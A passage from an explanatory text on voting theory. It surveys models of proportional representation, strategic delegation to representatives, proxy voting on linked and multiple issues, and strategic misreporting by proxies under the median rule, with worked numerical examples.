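De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni acknowledge that averaging every party's position is an extreme case, and they tried two other rules. In one, the parties form two coalitions before the election, and the policy averages only the positions of the winning coalition's parties. This resembles the party alliances in the French elections of 1951 and 1956. As long as no single voter can change which coalition wins, nearly all votes go to the two most extreme members of the winning coalition.

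Their example has 101 voters evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and six parties at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The three parties on the left form one coalition and the three on the right form another. In one equilibrium, everyone votes for the left coalition. Voters up to 0.28 choose the party at 0, the rest choose the party at 0.4, and the outcome is about 0.285. Even the voter at 1 supports a left-wing party, because a vote for the losing coalition would not affect the outcome. In another equilibrium, everyone votes for the right coalition and the outcome is about 0.71. The same electorate can therefore get very different policies, depending on which coalition people expect to win.

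Under the other rule, the policy is the average of the positions of the two parties with the most votes. Again, only two parties receive a substantial share of the vote, but they are not necessarily the two most extreme.

When the group decides two issues at once, the result depends more heavily on voters' preferences. De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2005), in *Extreme Voting under Proportional Representation*, place parties at the four corners of a square whose two dimensions are the issues. If what a voter wants on one issue does not depend on the outcome of the other, nearly everyone in a large electorate votes for a corner party. If some corners have no party, but each voter's loss is a weighted sum of their distances on the two issues, only parties that would touch a string pulled tight around all the party positions receive a substantial share of the vote.

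If voters' views on the two issues are linked, everyone voting for a centrist party can be an equilibrium, however many voters there are. De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni construct such an electorate, with a fifth party in the middle of the square. A vote for a corner party moves the outcome on both issues by equal amounts. A voter who cares about how the two are combined may find every such move worse than staying at the centre.

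### Parties that bargain after the election

There is a case for averaging as a rough model of parliamentary bargaining. If each member's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and their own position, the policy at the average of the members' positions minimises their total loss. De Sinopoli and Meroni note that negotiations can lead to this policy when failing to agree would be very bad for everyone.

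Cho (2013), in *Voting Equilibria Under Proportional Representation*, objects to the averaging model because parliaments decide by majority. The model predicts that only the Left Party and the right-wing Moderate Party would have won seats in Sweden in 1998, but seven parties did. Cho also cites a proof by Indridason that the two-extremes result fails if a party with a majority can carry out its own programme. Surveys reported by Orit Kedar give the averaging model some support, since they show voters supporting parties more extreme than themselves, but Cho's model explains this pattern differently.

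In Cho's model, a party with a majority of the seats makes the proposal. If no party has a majority, each party's chance of proposing equals its share of the vote. The proposal passes if parties with a majority of the seats prefer it to the status quo. A party that expects its ideal policy to fail therefore moderates its proposal, so a voter should compare the policies the parties would propose rather than their ideal policies.

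One of Cho's examples has 101 voters evenly spaced from 0 to 1, parties at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a status quo of 0.125. The party at 0.5 has the deciding vote. It accepts any policy at least as close to 0.5 as the status quo is, so it accepts anything from 0.125 to 0.875. The party at 1 would therefore propose 0.875. The six voters from 0.69 to 0.74 are nearer to the party at 0.5 but vote for the party at 1, because 0.875 is closer to them than 0.5. In equilibrium the four parties receive 19, 19, 31 and 32 votes, so small and central parties still have supporters.

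Under bargaining, a more distant party is attractive because it will have to compromise, whereas under averaging it is attractive because it never compromises and its full distance counts toward the average. Choosing a party by its expected proposals also takes far less coordination. In equilibria where every voter chooses this way, the party nearest the median voter always has the deciding vote.

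### Choosing a representative who wants less change

A follower may also want a proxy who will refuse proposals that go too far. *Strategic Voting and Conservatism in Legislative Elections* (Klumpp, 2010) models a legislature in which an odd number of districts each elect one representative by majority vote. A randomly chosen representative then proposes a policy. If a majority of representatives reject it, the status quo of 0 remains. Candidates cannot make binding promises, so representatives act on their own preferences, which are symmetric and single-peaked.

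A representative whose peak is 4 accepts any proposal from 0 to 8, since 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is. A representative whose peak is 2 accepts nothing above 4. The representative in the middle of the assembly therefore limits change to twice their own peak.

Suppose three districts have median voters at −2, 4 and 10, and a voter's loss is the distance from the outcome to their peak. The table shows what each district's representative would propose, depending on whom the middle district (at 4) elects.

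| Peak of the middle district's representative | Proposal from the district at −2 | Proposal from the middle district | Proposal from the district at 10 | Average loss for a voter at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The voter at 4 does best with a representative at 2. When this representative makes the proposal, the policy falls two steps short of what the voter wants, but when the representative from the district at 10 makes it, the policy is four steps closer than it would be if the voter had a representative at 4. Klumpp calls this insurance against extreme policies, although it does not depend on a dislike of risk. Each step the voter's representative moves towards the status quo shifts that representative's own proposal by one step but lowers the limit on the other's proposal by two. The voter stops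 gaining at half their own peak, because a representative any closer to the status quo would lower the limit below the voter's favourite policy.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much the districts disagree. Klumpp proved that if the most extreme district's median voter wants more than twice as much change as the middle district's median voter, at least one district elects a representative who wants less change than its own median voter does. If the ratio between the changes those two voters want is below 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of districts, every district elects someone who shares its median voter's position. Between these two thresholds, either outcome is possible.

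Voters can therefore get less change when they want more of it. In one of Klumpp's examples, five districts with median voters at −3, −2, 4, 4.4 and 4.5 each elect a representative who shares their median voter's position, and the average policy is 2.58. If the medians all move to the right, to −2, −1, 4.2, 9 and 10, the middle district elects a representative at 2.1 to restrain the last two, and the average policy falls to 2.1.

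Caution can also hurt voters in every district. When the median voters are at 3.5, 4, 4.5, 9 and 10, there is an equilibrium in which the first three districts all elect representatives at 2.25, and the policy is either 2.25 or 4.5. A majority in every district would prefer 4.5 for certain, but no district can secure it alone, because electing a bolder representative would also allow more extreme proposals from the other districts.

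### Choosing a representative who wants more spending

When representatives decide how to spend shared money, voters may want someone who is keener on spending than they are. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, argue that sharing the cost of local spending creates a conflict between districts, which their elected representatives bring to the legislature.

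Suppose two districts each value g units of their own roads at 10 × ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each unit costs 1, and the districts split the total bill equally. The legislature maximises the representatives' combined benefit minus the total cost. If the representatives share their voters' tastes, each district gets 10 units and a net benefit of about 13.0. But each district pays only half the price of its own roads, so its voters would like 20 units, which they can get by electing someone who values roads twice as much as they do. When both districts do this, each gets 20 units and pays 20, and its net benefit falls to about 10.0.

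Cheikbossian (2015) finds that strategic delegation to a central government can lead to too little or too much public spending, depending crucially on how districts share the costs.

*Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) combines the reasons for choosing a reluctant delegate and the reasons for choosing an eager one in a single model. Districts appoint delegates, who decide whether to carry out a public project and how much each district pays or receives. A majority coalition forms, bargains over the terms and taxes the districts outside it as heavily as the rules allow.

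A reluctant delegate gets better terms, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1956. In Harstad's model, bargaining gives each ordinary member of the coalition the same gain, measured by that member's own valuation of the project. Suppose that gain is 2. A delegate who values the project at 5 agrees to pay 3, and one who values it at 4 agrees to pay only 2. A district that values the project at 5 therefore gains 3 instead of 2 by sending the less enthusiastic delegate.

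But the same reluctance can leave the district out of the coalition, because coalitions take in the most enthusiastic delegates, who pay the most. The size of the required majority determines which danger matters more. If a bare majority is enough, being left out is costly, so districts send eager delegates. As the required majority grows, there are fewer outsiders to tax and more members to share the proceeds, so districts send more reluctant delegates.

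Unanimity would be the best rule in this model if districts represented themselves, because a smaller coalition ignores the costs it imposes on others. When districts send delegates, unanimity encourages each to choose someone reluctant, and worthwhile projects fail. The best rule therefore requires less than unanimity. Harstad suggests that the European Union fits this pattern, since the Council typically needs unanimity or a large majority and has a reputation for resisting change more than the Parliament does. That reputation is weak evidence, because the two bodies differ in many other ways.

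### What bargaining adds to a simple count

When votes are counted, a proxy's declared position enters the median or average directly. In bargaining models, representatives are free to act on their own preferences, so a follower is choosing a negotiator as well as a position. These models also assume a specific outcome if talks fail. In Klumpp's model, the middle representative can hold the others to a limit only because there is a status quo to fall back on.

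Klumpp's result also requires that talks end after one proposal. If the representatives can keep making proposals and do not mind waiting, the policy settles at the peak of the middle representative. Each district then does best by electing its own median voter, which matches the advice to followers under the median rule. Klumpp leaves open what happens when representatives are moderately impatient, because an equilibrium may not exist.

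Klumpp and Harstad both give each district one delegate with one vote, whereas followers in a proxy system can choose any proxy, and each choice adds to that proxy's weight. Cho's model is closer to a proxy system, since a party's vote share determines both its chance of proposing and its votes on the proposal. In Klumpp's model, the district chooses by majority, so a voter who wants a more cautious delegate needs most of the district to agree. A follower can name a more cautious proxy without anyone else's agreement, but a single vote in a large electorate will rarely change which proxy sets the limit.

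## When one proxy votes on several issues

Proxies often vote on many questions at once. Suppose a group decides several yes/no issues, each by majority, and each follower must choose one proxy to vote on all of them. A position is a list of answers, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the nearest proxy is the one who agrees with the follower on the most issues. Following the nearest proxy can be a mistake here, although it is always best on a single scale under the median rule.

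### Why only close votes matter

Suppose there are five issues and nine votes, and one follower wants yes on everything. Three proxies, P, Q and W, cast the other eight votes.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (4 votes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q (2 votes) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| W (2 votes) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes votes before the follower chooses | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
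| Yes votes if the follower joins P | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Yes votes if the follower joins Q | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

P is the nearest proxy, agreeing with the follower on four issues, while Q and W each agree on three. But the fifth issue fails by four votes to five if the follower joins P, whereas all five issues pass if the follower joins Q.

The first four issues already have six yes votes each, so the follower can't change their results. Only the fifth is tied, and it is the one issue where P disagrees with the follower. A follower's best proxy is the one who agrees with them on the tied issues, or on the most important of these.

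Followers rarely know in advance which votes will be tied. Let qⱼ be the chance that the other votes tie on issue j, and vⱼ the value the follower places on winning it. If these values simply add up across issues, a proxy is worth

the sum of qⱼ × vⱼ over the issues on which the proxy agrees with the follower.

The nearest proxy is therefore best if the follower cares equally about every issue and thinks they are all equally likely to be close. If the follower gives the fifth issue a 10% chance of a tie and the others 1% each, the follower wins an extra 0.04 issues on average by joining P and 0.12 by joining Q. Voters also rarely care equally about every issue. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) cites a 2023 Pew Research study in which Americans' views of which issues matter differed greatly by party.

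Cohensius and colleagues write that inactive voters have no reason to lie under majority rule, because majority rule is strategyproof. This holds in their model, where the population is so large that no single follower affects the result. But in the group of nine, the follower can gain by declaring 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, because the nearest-proxy rule then assigns the follower's vote to Q.

Groups can still do the same in a large population. Multiplying every number in the example by 1,000 gives 1,000 followers who want yes on everything. If they all join P, they lose the fifth issue by 1,000 votes, but if 501 of them join Q instead, they win all five.

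### A separate proxy for each issue

The follower avoids this difficulty if they can choose a different proxy for each issue, because they can delegate the first four issues to P and the fifth to Q. A yes/no issue has only two results, so a vote for the side the follower wants can never hurt them, whatever everyone else does. The follower should therefore delegate each issue to someone who agrees with them on it.

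Miller's scheme allowed this, and *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) lists delegation by topic among the basic components of liquid democracy.

Green-Armytage reaches a similar conclusion about representation. A voter who must choose one representative for all issues picks the person expected to vote closest to their true positions overall. Choosing a representative for each issue gives a closer match, unless the same person is the best choice on every issue. This proof also does not account for manipulation.

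Delegation by issue may also bring the group's decisions closer to what a majority wants. *Flexible representative democracy* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2024) studies a system in which voters elect a fixed set of representatives. Each voter's vote is divided equally among the representatives by default, but the voter can reassign it on any issue. The paper measures success by how often the result matches a direct vote with full turnout. Unequal weights that stayed the same on every issue had no discernible benefit over equal weights. Weights that changed from issue to issue could improve the results considerably, and the improvement grew as more voters reassigned their votes.

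### When the issues are linked

Delegating issues to different proxies can produce contradictory votes when the issues depend on each other. Suppose a town must decide whether to build a swimming pool, build a library and take out a loan, and it needs the loan if and only if it builds both. One proxy wants only the pool, another wants only the library, and a third wants neither. None of them wants both, so all three oppose the loan. A follower who trusts the first on sport, the second on books and the third on finance votes for both buildings but against the loan needed to build them.

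*Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (Christoff and Grossi, 2017) analyses this problem for logically connected propositions and discusses ways to modify liquid democracy to deal with it. Requiring one proxy for all three issues would make each follower's ballot consistent, but the majority decisions could still contradict each other. If a third of the votes are for the pool alone, a third for the library alone and a third for both buildings and the loan, each building passes by two to one and the loan fails by the same margin.

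Links between issues can also bring back the incentive to vote against one's own favourite plan. Suppose a follower likes the pool alone best, then the library alone, then neither, and likes having both least because of the debt. If the library is certain to pass and the other votes on the pool are tied, the follower does better to delegate the pool decision to an opponent, which gives the town only the library, than to a supporter, which gives it both buildings. The follower therefore has to predict the library vote to choose well on the pool.

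### How one proxy can come to decide everything

When a voter uses one proxy for several yes/no issues, delegation can overturn the majority on every issue. This contrasts with the median rule for positions on a line, where delegation never moves the outcome farther from the true median.

Suppose two proxies and five followers face three proposals. One proxy votes yes on all three, and the other votes no on all three. Two followers want all three to pass. Each of the other three followers wants a different proposal to pass and the other two to fail. If all seven people voted directly, each proposal would pass by four votes to three. With delegation, the three followers who mostly want no choose the no proxy, who then has four of the seven votes and defeats all three proposals.

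Direct voting would not please most of this group either, since four of the seven people would disagree with the result on at least two of the three issues. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* studies this problem, known as Anscombe's paradox, and gives an example with five voters. Using a separate proxy for each issue would produce the same results as direct voting, and so the same paradox.

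Cohensius and colleagues modeled voting on a very large number of issues. Each person has a fixed chance of disagreeing with the majority on any given issue, and the issues are otherwise independent. As in their work on voters positioned along a line, the proxies are a random sample of the population.

If a follower's chance of disagreeing with the majority is p and a proxy's is r, they disagree with each other on an issue with probability

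p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p).

A follower who disagrees with the majority on fewer than half of the issues, even one who dissents often, will usually agree most with the proxy who dissents least. For example, if followers and proxies dissent independently, a follower who dissents on 40% of issues will disagree with a proxy who dissents equally often on 48% of issues, but with a proxy who dissents on only 10% of issues, they will disagree on 42%.

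With enough issues, nearly all followers whose p is below one half therefore choose the same proxy. If these followers are more than half of the population, their proxy decides every issue. Cohensius and colleagues, who treat the majority's view as the correct answer, call this a "dictatorship of the best expert".

Whether proxy voting improves decisions depends on how many proxies there are. If people's chances of disagreeing with the majority are spread evenly from 0 to 2/3, the formulas of Cohensius and colleagues give these shares of issues decided against the majority's wishes.

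| Number of proxies | Each proxy has one vote | Followers choose the nearest proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 11% |
| 51 | 0.7% | 1.3% |

When five people have equal votes, the group often gets an issue wrong, so it is better to rely on its most conformist member. Among 51 people, individual disagreements mostly cancel out, and giving one person control loses that advantage.

Power was much less concentrated with real preferences. These came from approval ballots in the 2002 French presidential election, with each of the 16 candidates treated as a separate issue, and from people's rankings of sushi and of university courses. Proxies who agreed with the majority more often received more votes, but no single proxy dominated. The proxies who disagreed with the majority most often did not attract large followings either, because each disagreed about different things.

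Delegation reduced the error in every dataset except in very small samples from the French election, and its advantage grew with the number of proxies. The model predicts the opposite for large samples. These data are only a rough guide to votes on policy, since comparisons taken from one person's ranking of sushi are not independent issues.

Dispersed power also leaves more room for manipulation. When several proxies share the votes, different coalitions can form on different issues, and a follower's choice is more likely to change the outcome. No follower can do this alone when one proxy has a secure majority.

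### Followers who have judged only some proposals

Another difficulty is that followers have opinions on only a few proposals when the list is long. Project Catalyst, which funds projects on the Cardano blockchain, routinely receives several thousand proposals in a funding round. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) models an election in which the proposal with the most approvals wins. Each voter would approve or reject every proposal if fully informed, but has judged only some of them.

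Proxies publish a vote on every proposal. A voter compares these votes with their own opinions on the proposals they have judged, delegates if the two agree often enough, and otherwise votes directly. Amanatidis and colleagues assume that proxies know what every voter would want, have no preferences of their own and cooperate to elect the proposal with the most true support. They also assume that ties go to the proposal with more true support. Proxies that fail under these conditions will also fail under more realistic ones.

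A single proxy can fail badly if voters require agreement on more than half of the proposals they have judged. Suppose 100 voters would all approve one proposal, but none has looked at it. They form 50 pairs, and each pair has judged two other proposals that nobody outside the pair supports. One member likes both, and the other likes only the first.

With just two opinions to compare, each voter delegates only to a proxy who matches both, so a proxy can attract at most one member of each pair. To attract either member, the proxy must approve the pair's first proposal. The other member votes directly and also approves it, so it finishes one vote ahead of the proposal that all 100 would support. If the proxy attracts nobody, that proposal gets no votes. Therefore, at most two people truly support the winner.

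The results are better if voters accept a proxy who agrees with them on half of the proposals, and if all voters have judged the same ones. A single proxy can then always ensure that the winning proposal has at least a third as much true support as the best one. In some cases, though, no single proxy can prevent a proposal that five of eight voters support from beating one that all eight would approve.

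Two proxies are enough to elect the best proposal if voters will delegate to a proxy who agrees with them on at least half of the proposals they have judged, even if different voters have judged different proposals. One proxy approves everything and the other rejects everything, so every voter agrees with at least one of them on half or more. Once everyone has delegated, however, all the proposals have the same number of votes, and the best one wins only because the model breaks ties in its favour.

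Amanatidis and colleagues also ran experiments with film ratings from the MovieLens database. They used people's ratings of similar films to estimate their opinions of films they had not rated. More people delegated when there were more proxies, when voters required less agreement with a proxy and when voters had judged fewer films. The winner's true support also tended to rise, though sometimes only after several more proxies had joined. The researchers had added a film that nobody had rated but everyone would approve, so the setup favoured delegation.

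In this model, a proxy can agree with a follower on every proposal the follower knows about and still vote against the follower's interests on the others. The model's proxies are benevolent, but less scrupulous ones could exploit this by designing a list of positions to attract followers.

### Positions in a plane

The same difficulties arise when each issue is decided on a scale. Suppose the union sets pension saving and membership fees, each from 0 to 10, by taking the median on each scale separately. A follower wants 5 on both. Proxy A is at (5, 7) with two votes, B is at (9, 5) with one, and C is at (5, 0) with one.

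A is the nearest proxy, but joining A gives the outcome (5, 7), while joining B gives (5, 5), exactly what the follower wants. B's extreme position on pensions doesn't change the outcome on that scale, because three of the other four votes there are already at 5. If the follower could choose a separate proxy for each scale, choosing A for pensions and B for fees would give the same result. Choosing the nearest proxy on each scale would then always be best, as long as the follower's preferences on the two scales were symmetric and independent.

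Taking separate medians is strategyproof when people vote in person and care only about straight-line distance. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) cites earlier results showing that in a plane, every strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and responds continuously to their positions takes a median on each of two perpendicular axes, possibly with some fixed ballots added. The axes need not match the original issues. According to *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026), Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that with an odd number of voters, no strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and does not use chance performs better in the worst case than separate medians.

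Even taking the median on each issue separately does not stop a group of voters from gaining by misreporting their positions together, as *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes. Suppose three voters' positions on three issues are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median on each issue is 0, so the outcome is one unit away from every voter. If all three declared (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that would become the outcome, only about 0.82 away from each voter's true position.

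Taking each median separately also requires that the group can combine any result on one scale with any result on the others. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (2026) studies outcomes confined to a curved surface, where changing one component forces a change in another. On such a surface, every strategyproof rule that satisfies a form of unanimity is a dictatorship.

These results concern people who vote in person. Bielous and Meir left strategic proxies in several dimensions to future work. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a simpler case in which one person delegates several decisions to one agent and nobody votes. If each party's ideal action depends on the circumstances in the same way for every decision, setting the same rule for each decision separately gives the person the best possible worst-case result. Unlike this agent, proxies in a vote compete for followers,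 so taking a false position on one issue can gain them voting weight on all the others.

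## When proxies gain by misstating their own position

A proxy can gain from declaring a false position even when the group decides a single issue by the median rule. Bielous and Meir give an example with proxies at −1 and 1.5 and a follower at 0. If both proxies are truthful, the follower delegates to the proxy at −1, who wins with two of the three votes. If the proxy at 1.5 instead declares 0.99, the follower is slightly closer to this proxy and delegates to it, so the outcome rises from −1 to 0.99. This outcome is 0.51 from the second proxy's true position, instead of 2.5.

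Followers have no such opportunity, because they can only choose among the positions on offer, whereas a proxy's declaration creates a new one.

The lie works because it moves the proxy's declared position closer to the follower. If the proxy at 1.5 declared 3 instead, the follower would stay with the proxy at −1. Any declaration between −1 and 1 wins the follower, and the proxy at 1.5 prefers the highest. There is no best choice, because the proxy can always do better by moving closer to 1, but at exactly 1 the follower is halfway between the two proxies and might not switch.

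The example assumes that proxies must vote for the position they declare, so the false declaration works like an offer of compromise. The follower ends up 0.99 from the outcome instead of 1. If the proxy could declare 0.99 and then vote for 1.5, the outcome would be 1.5 and the follower would be worse off than before.

### When a lie can pay

Bielous and Meir proved that, if everyone else is truthful, some proxy can gain by lying if and only if no proxy is at the true median and there is at least one proxy on each side of it.

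To see why these conditions are sufficient, let m be the true median and suppose the proxy nearest to it is on the left, at a. By the lemma, the proxy at a wins. Now suppose a proxy on the right, at b, declares m instead. That proxy has not crossed the median, so the median of the declared positions stays at m and the outcome becomes m. The proxy at b prefers m to a because m lies between a and b.

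If either condition fails, no proxy can gain.

- Suppose a proxy is at m, so that m wins. A proxy to the right of m can change the outcome only by declaring a position to the left of m, which may move the median left. The proxy at m is still closer to the new median than anything to the right of m, so the outcome can only move away from the proxy who lied.
- Suppose all the proxies are to the left of m. The nearest one, at a, wins and has nothing to gain. The others want an outcome to the left of a, but declaring a position farther left changes nothing. Declaring one to the right of a either leaves the outcome at a or moves it to the right.

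In the union with proxies at 1, 5 and 9, no proxy can gain because the proxy at 5 is the median voter. Nor can any gain if the proxies are at 6, 8 and 9, since all three are above the median. But if the proxies are at 1, 4 and 9, the proxy at 4 wins when all are truthful, and the proxy at 9 can gain by declaring a position of 5.9. That attracts the followers at 5, 6 and 8, and the outcome rises from 4 to 5.9.

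Most groups with several proxies probably meet both conditions. If ten proxies are a random sample from a large population, the chance that all fall on the same side of the median is 1 in 512. But the gain may be small. For 100 random proxies on a scale from −1 to 1, the formulas of Cohensius and colleagues imply that the truthful outcome is typically within about 0.02 of the true median. A proxy on the other side of the median could then move the outcome by only about 0.04.

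### Proxies compared with vote-seeking candidates

In the theory of elections, candidates also move towards the median to attract support. In the model that Harold Hotelling proposed in 1929 and Anthony Downs developed in 1957, candidates choose positions on a line and each voter supports the nearest candidate. Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, shows that two candidates who care only about winning both choose the median. A candidate who would lose can tie by copying the other, and if they tie away from the median, either can win outright by moving there.

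*Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026) gives the same result for two candidates who maximise their votes, and identifies the assumption that everybody votes as the result's weak point. If some people don't vote when the candidates are too similar, a candidate who moves closer to a rival may lose votes as well as gain them.

Bielous and Meir's proxies care about the outcome rather than about winning votes. These goals conflict in the union with proxies at 6, 8 and 9. The proxy at 8 has only their own vote, but by declaring 5 they would attract the followers at 1, 2, 4 and 5 and hold five of the seven votes. A vote-seeking candidate would do this, but a proxy who wants 8 would not, because it lowers the outcome from 6 to 5.

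Osborne also describes two candidates who care only about which policy wins, and the result closely matches Bielous and Meir's theorem. If their favourite policies are on opposite sides of the median, both candidates declare the median in the only equilibrium. If both favourites are on the same side, the candidates need not move to the median. In one equilibrium, the candidate nearer the median declares their true position and wins, and the other does not want to pull the policy farther from both favourites.

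The two goals also lead to different results when there are more than two competitors. *Nearly Tight Bounds on Approximate Equilibria in Spatial Competition on the Line* (2024) cites a proof by Eaton and Lipsey that three vote-maximising candidates have no equilibrium. Proxies who care about the outcome do have one. If two proxies from opposite sides both declare the true median, neither can gain by declaring a different position, because the other keeps the outcome at the median. Additional truthful proxies cannot gain either, since declaring a position on the other side of the median could only move the outcome away from them.

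This stability depends on having a single issue. Duggan and Fey (2004), in *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates*, study two candidates who each declare a position on several issues at once. With two issues, equilibria can exist even when no position is unbeatable by majority vote, and they can persist after small changes in people's preferences. With three or more issues, equilibria almost never exist.

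### Proxies who respond to each other

In the first example, the proxy at −1 can declare −0.98 to win back the follower rather than accept an outcome of 0.99. The proxy at 1.5 can then declare 0.97. Bielous and Meir study long sequences of such moves. All proxies start by declaring their true positions, and then one proxy at a time changes their declared position to get an outcome they prefer to the current one. Every proxy keeps getting further turns, but the order is otherwise arbitrary.

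Bielous and Meir proved that when proxies act strategically, the outcome never gets farther from the true median than it would be if every proxy were truthful. The result assumes that proxies declare their true position whenever it is among their best improving moves.

This condition is mild because it only requires proxies to be honest when lying has no advantage. It ensures that the truthful winner always declares a position within Δ of the true median, so no other proxy gains by crossing the median to a point more than Δ beyond it.

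The bound alone does not bring the outcome to the median, so Bielous and Meir add the condition that a proxy whose true position is to the left of the true median never declares a position to the right of it, and vice versa. The median of the declared positions then never changes, so a proxy who is not winning can change the outcome only by declaring a position closer to the median than the current winner's.

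The new winner may then move part of the way back toward its true position. In the first example, the proxy at 1.5 might declare 0.2, win, and then declare 0.9, which still beats −1. The outcome is now farther from the median than it was at 0.2, but still closer than before this proxy took the lead.

### Concessions that shrink too fast

The outcome may never reach the median, even if each change of leader brings it closer. Bielous and Meir show this with the same three voters. The first concession reduces the distance from the median by 1/4, and each later concession is half as large as the one before.

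| Proxy who moves | New declaration and outcome | Distance from the true median |
|---|---|---|
| None (all truthful) | −1 | 1 |
| Proxy at 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Proxy at −1 | −0.625 | 0.625 |
| Proxy at 1.5 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Proxy at −1 | −0.53125 | 0.53125 |

The concessions add up to only 1/2, so the distance never falls below 1/2. The outcome never converges but keeps jumping from one side to the other, getting closer to −1/2 on one side and 1/2 on the other.

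Bielous and Meir rule this out by requiring each new leader to reduce the distance by at least a fixed fraction. For example, if every change of leader reduces it by at least 10%, the distance shrinks towards zero and the outcome converges to the true median. The 2023 version of their work allows some smaller concessions in between.

They argue that proxies would not insist on tiny concessions forever, because the benefit of conceding slightly less becomes negligible. They add that tiny concessions make up a shrinking share of the moves that would improve the outcome. But proxies do not choose moves at random. A proxy who thinks only about the next outcome always prefers the smallest concession that wins, so proxies in the model have an incentive to violate the condition.

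Restricting positions to whole numbers solves the problem more convincingly. Each concession is then at least one unit, so proxies who stay on their own side must reach the true median after a limited number of moves. Many real scales have a smallest unit, such as a cent or a degree, and voters are unlikely to distinguish between almost identical positions.

Reaching the median may still take a long time. If the truthful outcome is 3 points from the median and proxies can declare positions to the hundredth of a point, getting there by the smallest possible concessions could take about 300 moves. The model also assumes that followers' votes move to the nearest proxy after every change. A platform could do this automatically, but followers who had to name a new proxy each time would probably stop paying attention.

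A deadline creates another difficulty. In the three-voter example, the outcome is 0.99 if voting closes after one move and −0.98 if it closes after two. Whoever moves last gets an outcome on their own side, so proxies might hold back their real offer until the last move.

### Crossing the median

Bielous and Meir note that a proxy who can improve the outcome by crossing the median can do at least as well without crossing it, so it is reasonable to expect proxies to stay on their own side of the median in a single move. Their 2022 paper suggests that a proxy might still cross to draw rivals away from their positions, or to shift the median and make the group settle somewhere new.

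The paper gives an example with five voters at −2.5, −1, 0, 3 and 4, where those at −2.5, 3 and 4 are proxies. The truthful outcome is −2.5. The proxy at 3 crosses the median by declaring −2, which moves the median of the declared positions from 0 to −1 and the outcome to −2. The proxy at 4 then declares −1.5 and wins, and the proxy at 3 responds by declaring −1. Each move improves the outcome for the proxy who makes it, but all of them are poor choices. The proxy at 3 could have won at the start by declaring 2.4.

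Bielous and Meir conjecture, but have not proved, that proxies who cross to the other side would eventually return to their own. The 2022 paper stated that, when positions are whole numbers, every sequence of improving moves leads to the true median. The 2023 version restricts this claim to proxies who stay on their own side, and its appendix shows why the restriction is necessary.

The example in the appendix has nine voters. Three proxies are at −13, one is at −11 and one is at 12. The followers are at 0, 1, 5 and 5, so the true median is 0. The table shows each move the proxies make and the social cost (total distance) after it.

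| Move | Median of declared positions | Outcome | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proxies are truthful | 0 | −11 | 84 |
| The proxy at 12 declares 10 | 0 | 10 | 121 |
| The first proxy at −13 declares 9 | 1 | 9 | 114 |
| The second proxy at −13 declares 8 | 5 | 8 | 107 |
| The third proxy at −13 declares 7 | 5 | 7 | 100 |
| The proxy at −11 declares 4 | 5 | 4 | 83 |
| The proxy at 12 declares 5 | 5 | 5 | 86 |

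The last move depends on 4 beating 6 in a tie. If 6 wins instead, the proxy at 12 declares 6, the proxy at −11 responds by declaring 5, and the outcome is again 5. No proxy can then improve the outcome on its own.

The final outcome is 5 from the true median, compared with 11 at the start, yet the social cost has risen from 84 to 86. The total distance from the outcome has risen from 6 to 70 for the four proxies on the left and fallen from 78 to 16 for the other five voters.

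The three proxies at −13 cause this result themselves by declaring positions on the right, which moves the median from 0 to 5, away from what they want. The first of them could have declared −9 instead of 9 and won with a far better outcome. If all the proxies had stayed on their own side and kept responding, the outcome would have reached 0, with a social cost of 73.

A proxy can also raise the social cost without crossing. The largest increase in the table comes from the first move, in which the proxy at 12 stays on their own side and makes the best available response. This move brings the outcome one step closer to the median but adds 37 to the social cost. Five of the nine voters are closer to 10 than to −11, so a majority gains, but the voter at 0 gains only 1 while each of the four on the left loses 21.

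Proxies who stay on their own side therefore guarantee a low social cost only if the process runs to the end. If a deadline stops it early, strategic proxies may leave the group with a higher social cost than truthful ones would.

### What proxies know about followers

To stay on their own side, proxies need to know where the true median is, but followers may never reveal their positions.

Bielous and Meir conclude that proxy voting becomes strategyproof if proxies know only each other's positions. They compare two groups of five voters that look the same to the proxies. Both groups have voters at −50, −20, 10 and 50, and the ones at −20 and 10 are proxies. The fifth voter, a follower, is at 0 in the first group and at 40 in the second. In the first group, the proxy at 10 wins, and the proxy at −20 can gain by declaring −5. In the second, the proxy at 10 is the median voter, and nobody can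 gain.

Declaring −5 does no harm in the second group, but it would if the fifth voter were at −10. The proxy at −20 would then have won by telling the truth, and declaring −5 would change the outcome from −20 to −5. Without any information about followers, a proxy cannot rule out such a loss. The result means that no lie is safe in every case, but a proxy who thought the fifth voter was probably near 0 might still take the risk.

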